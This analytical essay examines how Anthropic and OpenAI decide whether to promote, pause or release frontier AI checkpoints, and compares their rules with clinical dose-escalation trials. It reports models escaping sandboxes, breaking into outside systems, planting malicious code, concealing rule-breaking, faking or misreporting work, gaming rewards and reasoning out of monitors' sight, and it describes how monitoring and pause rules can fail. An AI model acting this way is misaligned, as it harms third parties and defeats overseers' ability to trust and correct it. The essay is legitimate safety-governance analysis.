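Under version 3, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of using a compute step. In each report, it assesses the risk of catastrophe from its models and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, but the policy gives no number for "significantly".

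A third trigger covers models that only staff use. If Anthropic determines that such a model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has analysed, it has 30 days from that determination to publish an analysis, regardless of when staff started using the model. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview 42 days after opening the model to staff. Under the current wording, that would have been late only if the company had made that determination within the first 12 days.

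The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a second governing body. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals create similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and further acceleration looks likely. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. Anthropic had already tried outside review with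 a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025), which was reviewed by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

The largest change in version 3 is to what Anthropic promises when safeguards aren't ready. It promises to delay a model that has passed the automated research threshold in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. If a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic may still choose to pause but hasn't promised to.

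### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

When Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3 of its scaling policy, it explained that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave unclear results, and stronger models exist by the time such studies end. Governments had acted slowly, and some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

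Anthropic also argued that if one company paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from the day of the announcement, predicted that the move away from firm commitments would upset some people. It argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The 2023 text only partly supports this argument. It allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, giving a reckless rogue state as the example, but its definitions of the safety levels did not accept other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for Anthropic's own.

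People who relied on the promise to pause had good reason to do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called it perhaps the policy's most notable aspect, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces it from the first version through version 2.2. Anthropic's argument about careless rivals may be correct, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023 too.

Written reports also don't solve the problem of vague thresholds. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. According to the review, a survey about use of the model gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's conclusion may still have been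 right, but the policy doesn't require it to hold a model back when an outside reviewer finds its case unconvincing.

### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic published version 3 of its scaling policy and the first Risk Report on 24 February 2026, the same day it made Mythos Preview available to its staff. The most capable model covered in the report was the older Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was checked under a new procedure, separate from the Risk Reports.

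Until then, staff could use a new checkpoint as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. They could also run it as an agent, which writes and executes code on the company's systems with limited supervision. Mythos Preview had improved so much during training that Anthropic kept the first usable version from agent work for 24 hours and let only a small group of testers use it. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model might damage the company's systems from the inside.

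Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. An automated auditor tested the model in simulated situations, and in some runs researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. The team checked whether the model would deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning. They also replayed a week of real prompts from the company's coding agents, much as software engineers try a new version on copies of real requests. Security staff tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

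The model refused to steal either, even under pressure. In one case, it revealed a malicious system prompt to the user instead of following it. The team found no sign of consistent harmful goals and recommended internal use, and research leaders agreed.

The tests also produced some warnings. The model was better than its predecessor at completing side tasks without a monitor noticing, and could do more reasoning that left no readable trace. It sometimes claimed to have carried out steps that it had not, or knowingly submitted wrong proofs for hard mathematics problems. Anthropic had not written down what result would have stopped the release to staff, or at least had not published it, so readers can't tell how close these findings came to stopping it.

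### What the review missed

Anthropic later wrote that the review had not caught the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model under monitoring. It counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them with early versions:

- A researcher's simulated user told the model to escape from a sandbox and send a message. It did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked for.
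- The model came across an answer by a forbidden method. It worked the problem out again and took care that its final answer would not look too accurate.
- A researcher asked it to stop one evaluation. It stopped similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful.
- It published an employee's technical material on a public web page against the employee's wishes.

The company admitted that it hadn't known how risky these versions were when it gave them to staff. It estimated that early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. Automated monitoring of coding sessions found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million. The table gives the chance that reviewers would see such behaviour at least once, assuming every session resembled real use and they recognised every case.

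| Sessions in the review | Behaviour in 1 in 100,000 sessions | Behaviour in 1 in 1,000,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | practically certain | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | practically certain | 95% |

Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted test transcripts over the whole alignment assessment, which lasted much longer than a day. Even if the 24-hour review had produced 100,000 of them, it would probably have missed the rarer behaviour.

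Test sessions also differed from real ones. The worst incidents happened in long sessions on computers connected to a network, and the automated auditor had difficulty simulating very long ones. Testers had only a day, so they concentrated on blatant failures. Anthropic wanted few people to have access during the review, but a small group can't supply the variety of work that a whole company does. A lab could ease this conflict by adding staff in stages and granting the riskiest permissions last.

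Like sentinel dosing, the review can't catch harm that appears only after the waiting period ends. It is still worth keeping, because it might, with little effort, have caught a model willing to steal its own weights. Anthropic also judged it worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models, with rehearsals on earlier checkpoints and more tests inside the software its agents actually use.

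Despite the incidents, all versions of Mythos Preview seemed safer than Opus 4.6 on tests of what models choose to do. Anthropic attributed the model's greater danger to its abilities and to the new jobs that staff gave it. If a candidate causes harm half as often as the incumbent, but each case does five times as much damage, the expected damage is two and a half times as high. The 3+3 rule would miss this because it counts severe events without weighing how much damage each one does.

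### Release to partners

Anthropic changed the training several times in response to these incidents. It found no clear cover-ups in the final version, but still saw reckless shortcuts in less serious settings. The partners that received the model in April maintain important software, and Anthropic urged them not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

Anthropic decided against general release because it worried that attackers would use the model to find and exploit software flaws. It stated in a footnote to the system card that this decision did not come from the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, which version 2.2 had listed only as a subject for continued study, with restricted or phased access as a possible response.

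For the risks the policy does cover, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was acceptable. It rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". On automated research, the model beat the best human scores on every task in the company's test suite, so Anthropic could no longer use the suite to show that a model was safely below the threshold. Anthropic decided the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

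### Later Claude models

In June 2026, Anthropic again relied on judgement near a threshold when it assessed Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It concluded that the model was below the capability threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. When Fable 5's filters detect a request in a restricted area, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The system card also describes a case from internal use in which the model tried to pass off its code as a person's work to avoid a second review.

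Opus 5 followed in July. Anthropic judged that it was not more capable overall than Fable 5, so the rule about significantly more capable models did not apply.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after someone mistakenly left a testing partner's environment connected to the internet. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in one of its own tests. In response, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and halted the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It resumed most of this work after adding a monitor that can block an escape attempt before it happens.

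The same account describes two earlier stops. In February, engineers noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and adding many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. They discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, changed the training tasks and resumed. In April, the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them.

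Staff made these pauses because they had seen something go wrong, as doctors do after a dose-limiting toxicity, and Anthropic attributes none of them to a capability threshold. The February rollback is the closest thing in the company's record to lowering a dose. The monitoring had the same weakness as Google's canary system. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left faulty tasks in training.

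Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, ten days before the six-month limit. The report covered the company's models as of 15 July, the earliest cutoff the policy allows (30 days before publication), so it left out Opus 5. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept that rating for the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and said the recent incidents had made it less certain. The ratings have no numbers attached, so readers can't tell how much the estimated risk rose.

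The August report also disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that it was more capable than Mythos 5. According to the wording quoted in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic*, it was only slightly more capable overall and was weaker in some areas. If Anthropic judged that Model 2 posed no significantly greater risk than models already analysed, the 30-day rule did not apply, and the public could learn of it from the next regular report.

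The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported a safeguard failure in which contractors exchanged 133 million messages with Anthropic's models over eleven months without the filters that are supposed to block help with biological weapons. Contractors are probably less dangerous than the general public. But under the policy, these filters are a reason to accept more capable models, so a threshold gives little protection if they are switched off for some users.

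The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an outside review of the August report. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the Trust should at least request one next time, and that a month-old coverage date was too out of date given the current pace of AI. Anthropic argues that a later cut-off would force staff to add recent events in a hurry and make the report less thorough.

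### The missing error rates

As an escalation rule, the policy mainly governs increases in capability. It gives little guidance on how quickly a model should move from a few testers to all staff, or from partners to the public. Anthropic makes those decisions case by case, and they led to both the 24-hour review and the restricted release of Mythos Preview.

None of the three versions in the table includes an estimate of how often it would lead to a false promotion or a false hold. Some of the tests used in the decisions have numerical cut-offs, so their error rates can be calculated under assumptions. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to rate from 0 to 4 how much the model would help someone develop a catastrophic biological or chemical weapon. If a third of the experts, and at least three, had given a 4, Anthropic would have treated that as a meaningful sign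 that the model might have crossed the higher threshold. None of them gave a 4, and the median score was 2.

Suppose the panel had 15 members, so that five would have to give a model the top score of 4 to raise the alarm. If half of all such experts would give the model a 4, the panel would raise the alarm 94% of the time. The chance falls to 48% if 30% of experts would give a 4, and to 1% if 10% would. These figures describe how reliably the panel samples expert opinion. To turn them into a false promotion rate, Anthropic would also need to know what share of experts would give a 4 to a model that was dangerous, and it has no such model to test.

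Outsiders can check whether a company has followed a rule that contains a number. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit set by version 1 of its policy. Outsiders can also check the dates of its Risk Reports, but not whether a new model is "significantly more capable" than the last, because Anthropic makes that decision itself and has published no measure for it.

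## OpenAI's halted training, shelved model and proposed capability limits

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and shelved a model due for release in October. Like Anthropic, it has a written policy with capability thresholds, but only some of these decisions were based on a threshold. In November, its leaders proposed that all leading labs stop at shared limits, and suggested a number for measuring them. OpenAI has described the August holds in some detail but said much less about which results would end a hold or make it permanent.

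### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds for severe risks such as cyberattacks. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model, so training and testing already count as exposure at that level.

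The first version of the framework, from December 2023, also had Low and Medium levels. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* describes the top level of that older scale as the point to stop training and ideally return to an earlier checkpoint. The second version, from April 2025, allows OpenAI to keep training a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough. When it published a separate document for regulators in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

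A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them, all without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, uses almost the same words for its highest cyber tier and explains how the company decides whether a model has reached a tier. Automated tests with preset performance levels can rule out that a model has reached a tier, but they can't prove that it has, so experts weigh the test results with other evidence. When OpenAI has been unable to rule out that a model has reached a tier, it has treated the model as having reached it, much as the second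 version of Anthropic's policy required.

The definitions leave a lot to judgement, since they give no number for "many" systems or for sufficient safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

### The August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox during a cybersecurity test and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). Its monitoring had focused on staff use and the largest reinforcement learning runs, and didn't cover every test in which a model used tools. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it applied to customers at the time would have prevented the breach. CrowdStrike had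 a similar gap when it released its code in stages but sent content files to everyone at once.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reports that the company immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. The company then decided case by case which runs could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. During those two weeks, staff attacked OpenAI's own research systems to find weaknesses and extended the monitoring.

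OpenAI's second reason for caution was Astra, a model under development that had played no part in the breach. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which means that some of that work had been running without protections it now considered necessary. A lab that tests for a capability threshold only once a checkpoint is finished will usually discover late that the model has crossed it, because the model had the ability before anyone measured it.

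OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards. Like low doses in a drug trial, the smaller runs can miss a fault that appears only at full scale.

OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that it had restarted the large run on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It didn't report the results of the smaller runs, so outsiders can't tell whether any result would have kept the large run on hold.

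### The 30-minute rule

The new monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and any written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something concerning.

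If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, they must pause the activity.

This is the most precise stopping rule in OpenAI's account, and it resembles the European rule for healthy volunteers, under which dosing stops after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused. Under both rules, suspicion is enough to stop, and the people who want to continue have to produce the evidence. The two 30-minute limits apply only to activity that the monitors detect. If both limits hold, a dangerous activity can run for about an hour after detection, compared with the week that passed before OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach.

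OpenAI has not said how often the alerts are wrong, but an example with invented rates shows why the error rate matters. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 sessions are dangerous, and that the system raises an alert in 9 of them and in 0.1% of the harmless ones. Staff receive about 109 alerts, of which about 8% are real. If they clear 95 of the 100 false alarms in time, the rule pauses five harmless sessions and nine dangerous ones. But people who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss real ones, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did. If staff wrongly clear two of the nine real alerts, three of the ten dangerous sessions continue, including the one that raised no alert.

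The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, the monitoring covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, though this varies widely between tasks. A lab with a fixed supply of computing power could therefore do about 17% less monitored work (1 − 1/1.2).

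### Astra's release

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

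Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model at the Critical level. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders this access later. Having decided to release the capability, OpenAI limited its effects by restricting who could use it.

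The case for releasing Astra relied partly on tests of how it tends to behave. One test recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face breach, with very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI didn't give the number of runs. If there were 100, the rule of three puts Astra's true rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, and if there were 1,000, below about 0.3%. OpenAI had worked especially hard on making Astra respect security restrictions, so the result is good evidence that OpenAI reduced a known fault but weaker evidence about faults it hadn't thought of.

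Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made ten attempts would get at least one past Astra's refusals 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI relies on separate filters and account monitoring to stop many of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, and said it would adjust them to reduce these interruptions. It did not estimate how often the interruptions would happen.

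### From GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2

On 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company had introduced an alignment test that Astra had to pass before more staff could use it (Lehane, 2026). Lehane also promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it couldn't make safe enough.

Less than three weeks later, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in mid-November.

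OpenAI does not appear to have explained what it changed between the two versions. It may have retrained the model, started again from a different checkpoint or added safeguards around the model, and each of these would require different evidence. For example, if OpenAI retrained the model to correct the faults that the tests had found, it would need new tests to show that the model hadn't just learned to pass the old ones.

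OpenAI also does not appear to have published the standard that GPT-6.1 failed. The High and Critical thresholds are based on a model's capabilities, while the reported problems concern how GPT-6.1 tended to behave. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes tiers for loss of control, but these also depend on capabilities, such as whether a model can reliably escape detection. A model that deceives people twice as often, but no more skilfully, would stay in the same tier. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

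A published standard would also need to limit repeated attempts. Suppose an unsafe candidate has a 10% chance of passing the alignment tests by luck. If the lab changes the candidate without making it safer and tests it again, the chance that at least one of the two versions passes is 19%. After five attempts, it is 41%. GPT-6.2 may well be much safer than GPT-6.1, but passing the tests would be stronger evidence if OpenAI said how many versions it tested in between.

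### A shared limit and a yardstick

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published scores for 13 of the company's models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he proposed using such scores to compare models from different labs and set shared safety standards. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

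Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

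Their suggested yardstick, perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If these are p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model predicted the passage as well as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. If it had given every token a probability of 1, the perplexity would be 1.

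OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity, also called the pretraining loss. In the example it is ln 4, or 1.39. Engineers measure it after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and before reinforcement learning.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once the logarithm falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Labs would agree not to pass a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One possible milestone is a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

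If these are natural logarithms, that range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2. GPT-4o's score, about 0.904, corresponds to about 2.5. Small differences in the score can therefore separate very different models, so even a change in the second decimal place of a limit would matter.

The score is also falling quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. OpenAI's models would have taken 11 months to cross Pachocki's range of 0.02 at the old rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one. If labs spaced their limits 0.02 apart, the new rate would require them to demonstrate new safeguards about eight times a year.

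That estimate depends on a few recent models and a small sample of OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the curve, which extends to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model, as evidence that pretraining is still improving.

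Comparisons between labs are harder because each lab divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. The first treats the word as one token, so its perplexity on that word is 16. The second splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4, although it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would look closer to any fixed limit. Labs could largely correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens and testing on the same text.

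### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. Each lab measured loss on its own code, so readers can compare how fast the two companies' curves fall but not the scores themselves.

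Kaplan's first objection is that the loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of overall capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, also lists figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
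| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Between GPT-4o and o3, the capability index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's own curve also shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, so a limit based only on loss would have missed most of that progress.

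Kaplan also argues that a lab could change its score by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test, and that a cap on loss would push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. OpenAI had to pause reinforcement learning in August to secure its research systems, which gives some support to this concern. Anthropic would prefer to combine measures of overall capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research. It also offered to share data with OpenAI and other labs.

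These objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed perplexity "and other measurements". A rule could require a lab to stop when either of two numbers passed its limit. With limits of 0.89 for the loss and 145 for the index, GPT-4.5 would have reached the first and o3 the second. This rule would cause more false holds than either limit alone, and the labs would still have to agree on both numbers.

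A post from the next day gives a better reason to keep perplexity in the rule. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing down their reasoning. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and on this evidence low perplexity is a warning sign that monitoring may be getting harder. But the relationship isn't fixed, because a change in a model's design can also increase how much it reasons silently, so labs would need to measure that ability directly as well.

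### A lab's ability to stop

OpenAI has shown that it can interrupt valuable work. It paused training, delayed Astra by several weeks, accepted the cost of the new monitoring and shelved GPT-6.1 when it was close to release. Constantin also reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, and that OpenAI said this had "a real competitive cost".

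The decisions of 7 August and late September are better evidence of this than the pauses after the two escapes, because almost any company would stop to investigate after its software had broken into another firm's systems. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of test results, before the model was known to have harmed anybody, and in September it gave up a planned release for the same kind of reason. In 2025, by contrast, it had overruled its testers on GPT-4o and launched.

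But the holds with known endings were short. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning after two weeks, restarted the largest run ten days after announcing the hold, and released Astra 27 days after first warning that it might be Critical. It had a successor to GPT-6.1 on the market about seven weeks after news of the shelving. Short holds are reasonable if the problems were fixed. But they don't show what OpenAI would do if adequate safeguards took a year to build and a competitor was about to overtake it.

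The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* raised this doubt in August, citing commercial pressure and the lack of an outside referee. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work, but that "neither is stopping". Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, although it also halted the riskier parts of its own reinforcement learning for several weeks after incidents that summer. A shared limit could reduce the pressure on a lab that stops first, but only if the labs could check that all of them had stopped.

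Without published criteria, outsiders also can't tell from the holds how strict OpenAI is. Suppose one lab promotes a candidate only if it breaks rules in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, while another allows 1 in 100. Both would shelve a model that breaks rules in 1 in 50 tasks and release a successor that does so in 1 in 100,000, so their records would look identical from outside. They would differ only on a candidate between the two limits, such as one that breaks rules in 1 in 1,000 tasks, and outsiders would recognise that case only if the lab published the rate.

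## Which assumptions hold for model checkpoints

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published error rates for its promotion decisions. Statisticians have calculated error rates for several older rules, which the table compares with the labs' rules.

| Rule | What rises | Harm counted | Comparator | Evidence per step | Stops when | Known error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | Dose | DLTs in the first cycle | None | 3 or 6 patients | Two patients at one dose have a DLT | Passes a dose with a 40% DLT rate 31% of the time; stops at a 10% dose 9% of the time |
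| CRM | Dose | DLTs | Target DLT rate | All patients so far | Even the lowest dose is probably too toxic | Missed the right dose in 24–46% of simulated trials |
| BOIN | Dose | DLTs | Target DLT rate | Patients at the current dose | The lowest dose has a 95% chance of being too toxic | Missed the right dose in 28–60% of simulated trials |
| European rules for healthy volunteers | Dose | Serious reactions | Placebo | One volunteer, then the rest of the group | The drug may have caused one serious reaction | Not calculated |
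| Netflix's canary test | Share of traffic | Slow or failed video starts | Old version, running at the same time | Every start, checked continuously | The candidate is clearly worse | False alarms capped at a chosen rate; missed faults not reported |
| BAC error budget | Software version | Lost sensitivity or specificity | Every approved version | New patients | The budget runs out | At most 0.2 expected bad approvals per 15 months |
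| OpenAI's GPT-4o launch | Number of users | None directly; users' approval | Previous version | Prepared tests and an A/B test | No written condition | None published |
| Anthropic's scaling policy 3.4 | Capability | Catastrophes | Models already analysed | A Risk Report every three to six months | Certain competitive situations arise | None published |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capability | Severe harms such as cyberattacks | Fixed thresholds | Tests and expert judgement | Safeguards are insufficient | None published |

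A lab could adopt one of the rules with known error rates, but statisticians calculated those rates for patients, video streams and diagnostic programs. The rates apply to checkpoints only if the assumptions behind them also hold for checkpoints. The most important assumptions are that harm rises steadily with the dose, that it appears while someone is watching, that cases are independent, that a step can be undone, and that the subject doesn't react to being tested.

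### Capability as a dose

If a dose is too toxic, BOIN permanently drops that dose and every higher one. A lab that treats successive checkpoints as rising doses assumes that harm rises with capability, as toxicity does with dose.

Mythos Preview seemed to make safer choices than its predecessor but was more dangerous overall. Anthropic compared it to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a novice would by taking them on harder climbs. People also find a more capable model's methods harder to follow, and its users have more reason to leave it unsupervised.

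The frequency of harm can rise or fall. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in the project of a real software developer unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined how common such behaviour was by putting eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. It recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and the main reason each gave in its written reasoning when it held back.

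| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
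| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |

OpenAI's rates rise from model to model, as expected under a dose rule. Anthropic's rates jump with Mythos 5 and then fall to nearly zero. BOIN smooths its estimates so that the rate never falls as the dose rises. This would give Mythos 5 and the three later Claude models the same rate of about 19%, which is far below Mythos 5's observed rate and far above those of the later models.

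In these scenarios, GPT-5.5 has a clean record, and the rule of three puts its rate below 0.6%. But it held back mostly because it saw practical obstacles, so its record was a poor guide to how more capable successors would behave. Astra's 32% is less certain than the other figures because in 89% of its runs, its reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated.

The size of an improvement also depends on the test. In these scenarios, Mythos 5.1 attacked about 180 times less often than Mythos 5. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* cites Anthropic simulations in which the rate of severely harmful actions fell only from about 80% to 30%.

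Canary releases and the error budgets of Feng and colleagues still work across checkpoints because they test each new version directly. The CRM's curve and BOIN's elimination rule don't, since one checkpoint being good or bad doesn't establish that the next one will be too. They are better suited to steps in exposure, because the harm a checkpoint can do rises or stays the same when a lab gives it more users or more permissions.

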